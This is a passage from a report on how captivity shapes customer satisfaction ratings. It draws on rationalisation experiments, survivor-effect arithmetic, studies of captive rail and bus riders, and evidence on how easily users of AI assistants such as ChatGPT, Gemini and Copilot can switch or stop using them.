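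Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the first group did. Those who thought it was only likely viewed them less favourably than the first group, although this difference narrowly missed significance across the whole sample. Both effects appeared only among students who often drove in the city.

Another possible explanation is that students assumed a law certain to take effect was a good one, since nobody seemed to oppose it. To rule this out, the researchers told 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. The Indian version gave the same hints about whether the ban was sensible, but that ban wouldn't affect the reader. When the ban was certain to take effect, phoning while driving mattered less to people who read about the American version, by their own account, than it did to people who read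 about the Indian version. When there was even a small chance that officials would reject the American ban, phoning mattered more to them.

Only about 32 people read each of the eight versions of the text, and they answered straight after reading. Laurin and colleagues also expect some restrictions to be too sudden or too abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, however certain the restrictions are. The participants judged a rule and the freedom it took away, whereas people answering a satisfaction survey rate the product that is left. An employee could therefore come to accept the ban on other assistants without thinking any better of the permitted one.

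Attention matters as well as certainty. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. People seem to resent a restriction only when they notice what they have lost and think about it.

An experiment on emigration comes closer to testing captivity, because it varied how hard it would be to leave. As the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo* recounts, 28 Canadian women read that moving out of Canada would become either easier or harder. They then read about gender inequality in the country, including a 20% gap in starting salaries. The women who expected leaving to become harder were less likely to blame the country's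 system for the inequality. They excused something they had never chosen, which the photograph and poster experiments couldn't show. But the sample was very small, and a country means more to most people than software does.

### Before and after a restriction begins

Laurin later studied real changes as they happened in three field studies, reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). The first concerned San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that 29 residents answered the day before the ban began and 50 different residents answered the following week. The later group viewed the ban more favourably. Both groups were small and recruited through Facebook, so they could easily have differed from the start.

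The second study was stronger. Smokers in Ontario said how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where a new law was about to prohibit it. Laurin then asked again, reaching 127 of them two days before the law began and 121 two days after. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that those asked before the law began gave much the same answer as the first time, while those asked afterward said they had smoked less in those places than they had first reported. They had apparently revised their memories so that the law would take less away from them.

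For the third study, Laurin asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump's presidency in early December 2016, shortly before the January inauguration, and in the three days after it. After the inauguration, people were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive as to have become more negative. The shift also appeared among people who had wanted another candidate and among those who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration. Laurin had registered the analysis plan in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. But the study had no comparison group, because everyone lived through the same inauguration, and some of the change may have been ordinary goodwill towards a new president.

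Some changes shift opinion more than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while opinion moved less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage.

These studies suggest that the timing of AI assistant surveys could matter a good deal. Staff surveyed while waiting for a compulsory assistant may complain more than staff surveyed a week after it arrives, even if nobody has learned much yet about how well it works.

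### Who is left to answer

The survivor effect is the rise in current users' average score that occurs when dissatisfied users leave. If 60 of a product's 100 users rate it 80 out of 100 and the other 40 rate it 40, the average is 64. If 30 of the unhappy users then leave, the average among the remaining 70 rises to 74.3, even though the product is the same and nobody has changed their mind.

Now suppose nobody can leave, but the 40 unhappy users gradually accept the product and raise their ratings by about 26 points. The average is again 74.3. If they instead become resentful and lower their ratings by 10 points, the average is 60.

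| What happens | Ratings in the next survey | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays and nobody's rating changes | 60 people give 80, 40 give 40 | 64 |
| Thirty unhappy users leave | 60 people give 80, 10 give 40 | 74.3 |
| Nobody can leave and the unhappy users adapt | 60 people give 80, 40 give about 66 | 74.3 |
| Nobody can leave and the unhappy users grow resentful | 60 people give 80, 40 give 30 | 60 |

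A score of 74.3 can therefore come from a market where people leave freely or from one where they can't leave at all. Twenty-six points is a large change in ratings, and none of the experiments above measured anything on this scale. But smaller changes can also give the two markets the same score. If only 10 of the unhappy users left, the average would rise to 66.7, and a captive group would reach the same average if its 40 unhappy members raised their ratings by less than 7 points.

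The size of the survivor effect depends on how many people leave and how unhappy they were:

rise in the average = (share who leave ÷ share who stay) × (old average − leavers' average)

In the example, the rise is (30 ÷ 70) × (64 − 40), or 10.3 points. If 5% had left instead of 30%, it would have been about 1.3 points. The effect is small over a month in which few people leave, but it can build up over several years unless enough newcomers dislike the product.

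Publishing all the ratings would help distinguish the two groups that average 74.3, because 10 of the 70 free users still rate the product 40 and none of the captive users does. Surveying former users would also help. If the 30 who left still rated the product 40, including them would return the average to 64. YouGov's British satisfaction scores include former users, so the survivor effect should distort them less than it would a survey of current users alone.

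In marriage, the survivor effect and people's tendency to like what they cannot change can push average satisfaction in opposite directions. Gilbert and Ebert cite the psychologist David Myers, who noted that easier divorce should have raised the average satisfaction of married Americans by removing the unhappiest couples, yet satisfaction had fallen every year for 25 years. Myers suggested that people were less inclined to make the best of a marriage once they could leave it. This is a guess about one trend, and much else about marriage changed over the same period, but it is a reason not to assume that free exit always produces higher scores.

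### When captivity should raise a score and when it should lower it

Captivity can raise or lower reported satisfaction. The direction should depend on how permanent the captivity seems, how often people are reminded of it, how much they care and how bad the product is.

People are more likely to accept an arrangement they think is permanent. Staff who know their employer has signed a five-year contract for one assistant have little reason to keep comparing it with others. If the employer calls it a pilot and promises a review in the spring, staff have some hope of getting rid of it and may rate it lower as a result. In the experiments on speed limits and phone bans, that slight uncertainty was enough to make people resent the restrictions instead of accepting them.

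People are more likely to resent a restriction when something reminds them of it. An employee who uses a better assistant at home notices the difference every evening, and an error message saying that the company has blocked a website makes the restriction hard to ignore. An assistant that appears inside the word processor may not feel like a restriction, even if nobody can replace it.

How much people care seems to affect the strength of the reaction more than its direction. Frequent drivers rationalised a speed limit that was certain to take effect and resisted one that was uncertain, while occasional drivers did neither. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons*, likewise found that people judged an outcome more desirable as it became more likely, but only if they cared about it. Someone who works with an assistant all day should therefore react more strongly to being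 stuck with it than someone who uses it once a month, and averaging their responses could hide the reaction.

A bad enough product should get low ratings even from users who have no alternative. People can make the best of an assistant that is slow or a little dull, but it is harder for a law firm's staff to see the good side of one that keeps inventing court cases. Unhappy users who can't switch also stay in the survey, whereas those who can switch may leave, which raises the average among the users who remain. This difference grows as products get worse and more users are unhappy. When both products are poor, the captive product's score should therefore fall furthest below that of a rival whose users can leave.

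Brand-level and category-level captivity may also have opposite effects on satisfaction. The office worker can see other assistants, knows who blocked them and can ask for a change, all of which should encourage resentment. The translator who can't work without AI faces a situation that looks permanent and that no single person imposed. She has nobody to complain to, and she can still choose her favourite assistant, so she may barely notice that she has lost the choice of working without one. If the findings on certainty and attention carry over, she is more likely than the office worker to give a high rating. However, none of these experiments compared the two kinds of captivity, and few asked people to rate something they had to keep using.

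## How do people rate services they cannot leave?

Experiments on irreversible choices usually last minutes or days, but a railway or a power company may keep the same captive customers for decades. In surveys, these customers often rate the service somewhat lower than people with a choice do, but there are exceptions, and many captive customers are fairly satisfied.

### Monopolies and false loyalty

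Before the ACSI, Claes Fornell launched a similar index in Sweden, based on yearly surveys of customers of more than 100 leading companies in over 30 industries. *A National Customer Satisfaction Barometer* (Fornell, Liu and Kang, 2005) examined its first three years. Industries that relied heavily on satisfied customers coming back generally scored high, while those with more captive markets generally scored low.

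The low scores may have come from the product rather than from captivity. Satisfaction was also lower where customers wanted different things but companies all supplied much the same thing. A monopoly often offers one standard service, and the customers it doesn't suit would dislike it even if they were free to leave. Monopolies don't always score badly, either. Energy utilities, for example, scored 73 on the ACSI.

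Customers who dislike a service may keep buying it for years. Jones and Sasser called this false loyalty in *Why Satisfied Customers Defect*, a 1995 article in *Harvard Business Review*. StudySmart's *Jones & Sasser*, a summary for students, lists four causes: regulations that limit competition, high switching costs, proprietary technology, and strong loyalty schemes such as frequent-flyer programmes. Marketers call unhappy customers who have nowhere else to go "hostages". MSDBOK's *Customer Types*, a management guide, warns that hostages will leave en masse if the market changes.

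A company with many dissatisfied customers who cannot leave would learn more from a satisfaction survey than from its sales, which stay healthy until a rival appears. Satisfied customers, meanwhile, are often willing to leave. In *Why do customers switch?*, Mittal and Lassar (1998) found that as many as half of the satisfied customers they studied were inclined to change suppliers.

### Switching costs and the decision to stay

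If a service is hard to leave, people will tend to stay whether they are happy or not, so their satisfaction should predict what they do less well. Nagengast, Evanschitzky and colleagues call this the lock-in effect in *New insights in the moderating effect of switching costs*. They gathered 47 samples in which researchers had tested for it. Higher switching costs weakened the link between satisfaction and buying again in 21 samples, strengthened it in 10 and made no clear difference in 16.

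The link between satisfaction and buying again may be strongest when switching costs are moderate. When switching is easy, people may try a rival out of boredom or curiosity, even if they like what they have. A small obstacle deters these casual switchers, so most of the people who still leave are dissatisfied. A large obstacle keeps dissatisfied customers from leaving too. When Nagengast and colleagues sorted 42 published results by the level of switching costs, the correlation between satisfaction and buying again was highest in the middle group. However, 38 of the 42 results were based on what customers said they would do, rather than what they did.

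The researchers also surveyed about 1,800 customers of a European food retailer and matched their answers to a year of spending recorded on their loyalty cards. They measured satisfaction with the same three kinds of question as the ACSI. The average was high, at 6.35 out of 7, as one might expect when only existing customers answer. But the correlation between satisfaction and spending was just 0.15, and customers can be very satisfied with a supermarket yet do most of their shopping at one closer to home.

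In the same survey, customers who perceived higher switching costs were more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.33. The correlation was also positive among customers of a do-it-yourself chain (0.58), a bank (0.24) and a business supplier (0.19). The questions covered every kind of switching cost, and people who love a shop have more to lose by leaving it, which would explain a positive correlation even if switching costs are a kind of trap.

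Affection can also weaken the link between satisfaction and staying. Rice Business' *Making Beautiful Music*, an article on the meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues, reports that satisfaction mattered less to repeat business when relational costs were high. Customers who liked a company and its staff were more forgiving when something disappointed them. The effect was weaker for procedural and financial costs. Dissatisfied users who stay with an AI assistant may therefore be attached to it rather than trapped.

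### Feeling captive on Swiss railways

Furrer and colleagues asked customers directly about captivity in *Customer captivity, negative word of mouth, and well-being* (2021). They mailed questionnaires to 3,150 people chosen at random from the phone book in French-speaking Switzerland and got 1,017 usable replies. Each person answered about the railway, the postal service or their mobile phone company. The railway and the postal service are near-monopolies in Switzerland, and phone companies often hold customers through long contracts or high switching costs.

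The researchers measured captivity by asking customers whether they felt they had a choice of provider, whether they felt constrained to use the current one, and whether they thought switching would be difficult. The researchers also asked about anger, annoyance, disappointment and the feeling of being held hostage, and combined the answers into a score for what they call captivity emotions. People who felt more captive reported more of these emotions in all three services.

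| | Railway | Post | Mobile phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 327 | 352 | 338 |
| Average satisfaction (1 to 9) | 7.20 | 7.06 | 7.32 |
| Average captivity emotions (1 to 9) | 3.62 | 3.58 | 3.82 |
| Correlation of captivity emotions with satisfaction | −0.48 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| Correlation with perceived quality | −0.33 | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| Correlation with criticising the company to others | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

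Satisfaction averaged more than 7 out of 9 in every service, including the two near-monopolies. A tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain this, because the satisfaction questions were criticisms of the company, so agreeing with them lowered the score. Most customers of the near-monopolies seem to have been reasonably content with a provider they could hardly avoid. Rail passengers were content even though their agreement that tickets were too expensive averaged 7.5 out of 9.

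Within each service, though, people with stronger captivity emotions were less satisfied. Among rail passengers who rated the quality of the service equally, satisfaction was about a third of a point lower for each extra point of captivity emotions. For phone customers, the difference was about half as large.

The link is partly a result of how the researchers measured captivity. Their measure included anger, annoyance and disappointment, which any dissatisfied customer might report, captive or not, so they may have measured some of the same dissatisfaction twice. When they used the three plainer questions about choice and constraint instead, captivity was still related to ratings but explained less of the variation in them.

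This result seems to clash with the supermarket survey, where people who expected to lose out by switching were happier, but the two surveys measured different things. A shopper can expect to lose out by leaving without feeling constrained, whereas few people would say they felt held hostage by a company they liked. AI users who say it would be hard to switch could therefore include contented users as well as trapped ones.

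### Bus and train riders with no car

Public transport allows a comparison within one service, because people who could have driven ride the same buses as people who couldn't. Transport researchers call riders with a realistic alternative "choice riders" and those without one "captive riders".

Zhao, Webb and Shah (2014), in *Customer Loyalty Differences Between Captive and Choice Transit Riders*, found that captive riders in Chicago were less happy with the service than choice riders. They reported more problems, and each additional problem significantly lowered their ratings of service quality. They kept riding anyway, and their view of whether the service was good value was not significantly related to their loyalty, presumably because they had no alternative to compare it with.

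Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How is public transit in the megacity peripheral relocatees' area in China?*, asked riders whether they had a choice. They surveyed a suburb of Shanghai to which the government had moved people from demolished housing in the city centre. Of the 124 people who relied on public transport for their most frequent trip, 89 said they had no other option and 26 said they preferred or enjoyed it.

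Captive riders gave 11 aspects of the service an average of 2.72 out of 5, and choice riders gave 2.85. The gap was wider for the length of their usual trip (2.21 against 2.58), and captive riders said they complained more often. But captive riders rated the operating hours slightly higher than choice riders did. With only 26 choice riders, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested for differences across four groups, including people who travelled by car or moped, but did not test the two groups of riders separately. Car users gave public transport the highest average, 3.06, perhaps because they seldom had to wait for it.

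A study in Beijing found the opposite. Deng and Nelson (2012), in *The perception of Bus Rapid Transit*, surveyed users of a bus rapid transit line, a bus service designed to run more like a railway. Captive users were more satisfied than choice users with its reliability, its comfort and cleanliness, and the service overall. The study used 525 questionnaires, so the result doesn't come from a tiny sample.

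Different standards of comparison could explain the conflict. Someone who has always depended on ordinary buses may compare a fast new line with those buses, while a car owner compares it with driving. In Thibaut and Kelley's terms, the captive rider has a lower comparison level, so the same bus exceeds it by more. The effect would reverse when a service gets worse or when people move somewhere with fewer buses, as many residents of the Shanghai suburb had done.

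Guan and Wang (2024), in *Examining the roles of transport captivity and travel dissonance in travel satisfaction*, analysed a 2018 household survey in Shanghai and found signs of both discontent and tolerance among captive public transport commuters. These commuters were less satisfied than other public transport commuters, but preferring another way to travel lowered their satisfaction by less.

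It is harder to tell whether satisfaction matters less to the loyalty of captive riders. In *Enjoying loyalty*, van Lierop and El-Geneidy (2016) used surveys of 9,370 riders in Vancouver and 2,568 in Montreal, and counted people as captive if they had a low income and no access to a car. In Vancouver, satisfaction with the bus predicted loyalty equally strongly for captive and choice riders (the coefficient was 0.31 for both), which appears to contradict the lock-in effect. But the loyalty score included overall satisfaction, so the two measures would correlate to some extent anyway, and they did not check who actually stopped riding.

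Car ownership is also a rough guide to captivity. In the Shanghai suburb, about half of the few riders with a car in the household still said they had no choice, perhaps because somebody else was using it. Conversely, *A New Market Segmentation Approach* (van Lierop and El-Geneidy, 2017) classed about 13% of riders in the two Canadian cities as "captive by choice", meaning they had no car but could probably have afforded one.

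TransitCenter (2016), an American research and advocacy group, surveyed more than 3,000 riders in 17 regions and argues that the captivity of riders is "severely overstated". According to Streetsblog USA's *The choice vs captive transit rider dichotomy is all wrong* (2016), people with and without cars both rode more in walkable neighbourhoods with frequent service. People who can't give up the bus can still take it less often, so how often they ride may reflect what they think of it. Likewise, an office worker who must use a particular assistant might open it only when they have to.

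### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. A company that loses customers learns that something is wrong but may not learn what, whereas customers who complain can name the fault. Hirschman worried that the customers who care most about quality would often be the first to leave, and the company would lose its best critics.

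Suppose an AI assistant gets worse and 40 of its 100 users become unhappy. If switching is easy, 30 of them might leave without complaining, and four of the ten who stay might complain. If nobody can leave and the same 40% of unhappy users who stay complain, the company receives 16 complaints instead of four, although the assistant is no worse and no more people dislike it.

Complaints therefore give a fuller picture of discontent when users cannot leave, because the unhappiest users are still there to complain. They are also more valuable as evidence, because a captive market lacks the departures that reveal some of the discontent in a free one. Comparing raw complaint counts between the two markets is misleading for the same reason, and in the example it makes the captive product look four times as bad.

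Captive users may be less willing to complain than other users, contrary to the assumption in the example, because a complaint has less force when the company knows the customer can't leave. Furrer and colleagues interviewed 20 Swiss customers about times when they had felt captive. One rail passenger wrote to customer service about an expensive journey that went wrong, and never got a reply. A postal customer who had joined a collective complaint felt no less angry afterwards.

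Others had given up. One said of collecting parcels from the post office, "It is like taking the garbage out." Some resigned customers called themselves indifferent but could still sound annoyed or powerless when they talked about it. The most common response was to criticise the company to friends and family, which often made people feel better but gave the company no direct feedback. The interviews show that a captive customer's silence is weak evidence of contentment, though they can't show how common resignation is, because the interviewees were picked for having such experiences. A provider that receives few complaints from captive users would do better to ask whether they are happy than to assume it.

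Even a monopoly may benefit from satisfying its customers. ACSI's *Does customer satisfaction matter in monopolies like energy utilities* (2026) reports research finding that higher satisfaction reduced utilities' costs. Unhappy customers can be expensive to serve even when they can't leave, for example if they keep phoning to complain.

### Does captivity itself lower the ratings?

Most of these studies compared different people at a single time, so they can't easily separate the effect of captivity from that of poor service. Mokonyama (2018) points out that a public transport operator trying to save money may find it convenient to minimize improvements for captive riders, or even to cut their service. Captive riders would then give low ratings because their buses were worse.

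Guan and colleagues put satisfaction with public transport in the Shanghai suburb at 60 out of 100, while a separate survey of 2,211 people had found 80 for Shanghai. Within the suburb, captive and choice riders differed by the equivalent of only about 3 points. Where people lived seems to have mattered much more than whether they had an alternative, although the two surveys may not have asked quite the same questions. Captive riders were also older and less likely to have a job, which could have affected their ratings too.

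Dissatisfaction can also make people feel captive. Furrer and colleagues quote a Swiss traveller who wrote "It's a shame there's no competition" on the railway's Facebook page after a delay made her miss a connection and wait an hour and a half for a bus. She had no more choice when her train was on time, but she probably thought about it less. If bad service reminds people that they are stuck, feeling captive and being dissatisfied will be correlated in surveys even if captivity has no effect on satisfaction. Classifying riders by whether they own a car avoids this problem, but the two groups also differ in income and neighbourhood.

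In *Analyzing travel captivity by measuring the gap in travel satisfaction*, Humagain, De Vos and Singleton asked 565 commuters in Portland, Oregon, to rate their latest trip to work and the same trip by their most likely alternative means of travel. They treated people who expected to be happier with the alternative as captive. By this measure, car users were the most captive. Car users whose alternative was walking or cycling expected it to be 0.44 points better on a seven-point scale, while public transport users whose alternative was a car expected the car to be 0.49 points worse.

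The measure relies on people's guesses about a trip they didn't make. The researchers acknowledge that it also counts people as free if they like their current way of travelling best, even if they have no other. It would therefore class the satisfied but captive office worker from the earlier examples as free.

Car commuters are nevertheless a useful parallel to category-level captivity. Someone who lives far from any bus stop can't do without a car but can usually choose which one to buy, like the translator with her assistants. A public transport rider with no car often has neither choice. Guan and Wang found that captivity was associated with lower satisfaction among public transport commuters, but with no difference or higher satisfaction among car commuters. This fits the idea that people resent category-level captivity less when they can still pick a favourite. It is only a hint, because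 private cars are also more comfortable than crowded buses, which alone might make depending on them easier to bear.

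## How free are users of AI assistants to leave?

Unlike a Swiss rail passenger, who has no other railway to try, someone who dislikes ChatGPT can open Gemini or Claude in another browser tab, usually without paying. Most people who use assistants at home therefore have a practical alternative. But trying a rival is easier than switching to it for good, and giving up AI altogether may be harder than either.

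### Using more than one assistant

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI. Zou recruited them through Prolific, an online panel, and weighted their answers to match the age and education of American AI users. The table gives the results for the five best-known assistants. A person's main assistant is the one that handles most of their tasks, and the last column is the third divided by the second.

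| Assistant | Have heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant | Share of its users who make it their main one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |

Multihoming, or using two or more competing assistants in the same period, must be very common in this group. Within a month, 85.7% used ChatGPT and 77.4% used Gemini, so at least 63% used both. The figures for all eight assistants in the survey add up to an average of about 2.9 assistants per person.

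Four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different main assistants for different kinds of task, such as Claude for programming and ChatGPT for looking things up.

The other 57% aren't necessarily stuck. People whose main assistant was Gemini were the least likely to divide their tasks (38%, against 51% for Claude), yet they also gave switching costs the lowest score of any group as a reason for their choice, 2.9 out of 5. Many of them seem to have settled on Gemini because it was good enough. Habit also plays a part, since even Claude's main users, who gave it the lowest score of any group, rated it 3.3.

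Zou works for Profound, which helps brands track how they appear in AI answers. Profound doesn't sell an assistant, but its services are worth more if consumers use several. People who join online panels may also be more eager than most people to try new software, and weighting by age and education wouldn't correct for that.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found similar habits in late 2025. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the past six months and 52.9% had used at least three. However, these users were enthusiasts, recruited mostly through Reddit communities about AI and productivity, and nearly 80% used AI every day.

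Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, since a user can open a different browser tab. They inferred this from how many assistants people used and didn't ask about the costs themselves. Zou's survey did ask people to rate switching costs, and even the lowest group average was close to the middle of the scale. Someone who has used one assistant for two years can easily open another, but their past conversations won't be there.

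Multihoming can also hide captivity. An office worker who has to use Copilot at work and chooses ChatGPT at home counts as a user of two assistants, but is still captive during working hours. This could be common, because employers or schools provide 72% of the paid Copilot plans in Zou's survey.

### Why do people rate their first assistant higher?

Awan and colleagues asked 139 ChatGPT users whether it was the first AI assistant they had used. The 100 who said yes gave it an average satisfaction rating of 4.16 out of 5, and the 39 who had started with a competitor gave it 2.82. That gap of 1.34 points is far larger than the differences between the average ratings of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, which were within 0.02 points of each other.

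One explanation is anchoring, in which people judge later assistants by the standard of their first. Someone who learned to use AI with Claude may notice what ChatGPT does differently. In Thibaut and Kelley's terms, the two groups would have different comparison levels. Another explanation is status quo bias, a preference for an option because it is familiar. In both cases, part of the high rating would come from the order in which people tried the products.

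The survivor effect could also produce a gap, because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it, leaving the contented ones to answer. Suppose the people who started with ChatGPT originally liked it no more than the others did, averaging 2.82 out of 5. For departures alone to raise their average to 4.16, 42% of them would have had to leave even if every leaver had given the lowest possible rating, or 62% if the leavers had averaged 2. Departures on that scale are hard to believe, so the survivor effect probably explains only part of the gap.

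A simpler possibility is that many of the 39 preferred another assistant all along and used ChatGPT as a backup. Only 12 of the 139 ChatGPT users said they had switched to it from another main assistant, so at least 27 of the 39 had tried a competitor first without making such a switch. If ChatGPT was their second choice, that would explain a low rating without anchoring or habit.

The comparison was exploratory and one of the groups was small, but it suggests that an assistant's satisfaction score can depend heavily on what share of its users started with it. In this sample, 72% of ChatGPT's users had started with it, compared with 29% of Claude's and 20% of Gemini's.

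People may also underrate assistants they have never used. In Zou's survey, 41% of those who knew of Claude but didn't use it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Either using Claude builds trust, or people who already trust it are more likely to start using it. If use builds trust, some people stay with their current assistant partly because they underestimate a rival, and they might become less satisfied with their current one after trying the rival.

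### Memory and attachment

An assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations can save them a lot of explaining. Its stored history may show that they are vegetarian, that their daughter is applying to universities and that they like short answers. A rival assistant starts without this information. Zou lists conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files among the things that make switching harder as people keep using an assistant.

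Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that this also gives the company power over the user. The company can store and search all their conversations, while the user forgets most of what was said. A financial assistant might remind someone that they regretted their impulsive purchases last January. That could be useful, but the user then depends on the assistant for an account of their own past.

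Dorri and Zwick expect the effect to be stronger in long relationships, in sensitive areas such as health and money, and when one assistant covers many parts of a person's life. They expect it to be weaker when users can see and delete what the assistant has stored, or when the law lets them take their data elsewhere. These are predictions from theory, and nobody has yet shown how many users stay with an assistant because of its memory.

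Users can partly get around the problem by asking an assistant to write out what it remembers about them and pasting the result into a competitor. This takes a few minutes and may be enough for someone who mainly wants the new assistant to know their job and tastes. It doesn't transfer the original conversations or any links to other software. Memory is therefore more of an inconvenience than a trap for most people, though the inconvenience grows with everything they add.

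Emotional attachment is harder to transfer to a new assistant. In Zou's survey, between 28% and 38% of users in every age group used AI for companionship, with no clear trend by age. Using an assistant for company now and then doesn't make somebody attached to it, so the share who would find leaving painful is probably much lower. For those users, pasting a summary into another assistant may be a poor substitute, because the new one will sound different even if it has the same information.

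Most people who would miss an assistant presumably like it, so only those who have come to dislike it and stay anyway are captive.

### Bundles and defaults

Bundling can give people an assistant they never asked for. In Australia in October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscriptions, which include Word, Excel and Outlook. The annual price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159. Microsoft emailed subscribers about the new price and told them how to cancel. It didn't mention the Classic plan, which kept the old features and price without Copilot.

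The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had misled roughly 2.7 million customers. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* says that subscribers could find the Classic plan only by starting to cancel. The regulator believes that many would have chosen that plan if they had known about it. It also says that few people would cancel lightly because there are "limited substitutes" for the bundle.

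Microsoft apologised and offered refunds, as iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports, but it is contesting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, describes the defence Microsoft has since filed. Microsoft accepts that its emails and original blog post left out the Classic plan. It argues that the plan was a temporary "retention offer" for people about to cancel, and that subscribers expect software to keep changing. It also points to a January 2025 post that did mention the plan. Maddocks thinks Microsoft will find it difficult to persuade the court. The court had not delivered judgment as of early December 2026.

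Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation into Microsoft in July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, Microsoft gave existing subscribers Copilot at no extra cost until their subscription ended, then moved them to a more expensive plan by default. The CMA's *Microsoft* (2026) lists July to December as the evidence-gathering period and states that the regulator has made no finding. A separate CMA inquiry into Microsoft's business software, which employers buy, also covers Copilot, according to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business*.

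Microsoft's home subscribers were tied to Word and Excel much more than to Copilot. They could ignore Copilot and use ChatGPT, and from January 2025 they could switch it off. However, many didn't know they could avoid paying for it by moving to the Classic plan. These subscribers may be happy with Copilot, but a high rating from them doesn't show that they would have chosen to pay an extra A$50 a year for it.

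Meta, which owns WhatsApp, banned other companies' AI assistants from the app and later offered to let them back in for a fee. In June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore their access until it finishes investigating, or until June 2029 at the latest. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the Commission considered the fee too high for competitors to sustain. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that some of the world's largest companies would be using a paid service for free.

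The Commission later published its full decision. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that it rejected Meta's argument that rivals didn't need access to WhatsApp. Users could still reach those assistants through the rivals' own apps and websites, so the ban only made them less convenient. Convenience might still determine which assistant someone uses if they do nearly everything on their phone through WhatsApp.

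Companies can also promote an assistant through the design of their software. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collects 90 examples from 53 programs and apps. Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of the conversation list, where users couldn't remove it. WhatsApp's search bar, which people used to find contacts and old messages, also began to direct them to Meta AI. Photoshop opened with a pop-up about generative AI, and after users closed it, a second message suggested the same feature.

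Beignon and colleagues gathered these examples from their own software, from people they knew and from social media, so the collection can't show how common such designs are. Users who can't remove an assistant can still use another. The more likely effect on a survey is that it will count some people as users of an assistant they opened out of curiosity or by accident.

Most assistants that come with other products don't have many devoted users, which suggests that bundles and defaults aren't enough to hold people. In Zou's figures, only 12% of Copilot's users and 3% of Meta AI's make it their main assistant. Morning Consult, an American polling company, found that active use of Meta AI had fallen from about 26% to 22%, and concluded that preinstallation alone wasn't building lasting preference.

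Gemini is at least a partial exception. Google has built it into products that people already use, a third of its users make it their main assistant, and it has been gaining ground. Easy access may help an assistant much more if people would like it anyway.

### Have people been leaving ChatGPT?

In YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), the share of American AI users who liked or preferred using ChatGPT most fell by 5.9 percentage points between February and July. Gemini gained 6.8 points, Copilot 3.0 and Claude 0.8. Over the whole period, ChatGPT led with 33.7%, against 18.2% for Gemini.

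In Britain, ChatGPT fell from 35.8% in March to 30.7% in July, and Gemini rose from 7.0% to 11.4%. These changes are much less certain. YouGov had only just begun tracking AI brands in Britain, and it guarantees only that it had over 100 respondents in March. If the sample was close to that size, the margin of error on ChatGPT's March figure would be about 9 points either way, more than the fall itself. Copilot also moved in opposite directions in the two countries, losing 2.6 points in Britain.

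The share of AI users who prefer ChatGPT can fall without anyone leaving it. Someone who now prefers Gemini may still use ChatGPT every day. The share can also fall without anyone changing their mind. If 40 of 100 AI users prefer ChatGPT and 20 new users arrive who all prefer something else, ChatGPT's share drops from 40% to 33%.

Awan and colleagues asked about switching. Of the 14 people who had moved to Claude as their main assistant, 11 had come from ChatGPT, as had 18 of the 21 who had moved to Gemini. Most respondents had probably started with ChatGPT, which would explain why most switchers came from there. The numbers are too small to estimate how often people switch, but they show that ordinary dissatisfaction or curiosity can be enough to make someone switch.

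Some users may also be unhappy without having found anything better. Among the 45 Claude users in the survey, those who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude (correlation −0.39). Awan and colleagues suggest that these people may still be searching. They are free to leave Claude yet still rate it low, as one would expect in a market where people compare products before switching.

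### Could users do without AI?

Being unable to do without any AI assistant at all is a separate kind of captivity. In February 2026, about half of American adults used AI chatbots, and roughly one in four used them daily (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The adults who didn't use them evidently get by without them.

The users may not be able to stop as easily. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) shows that 61% of adults under 30 used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those 65 and over. A retired person loses little by not using AI, but a student or a young programmer may be competing with people who use it. In Zou's survey, at least 80% of AI users in finance, healthcare, information and professional or technical services used AI for work.

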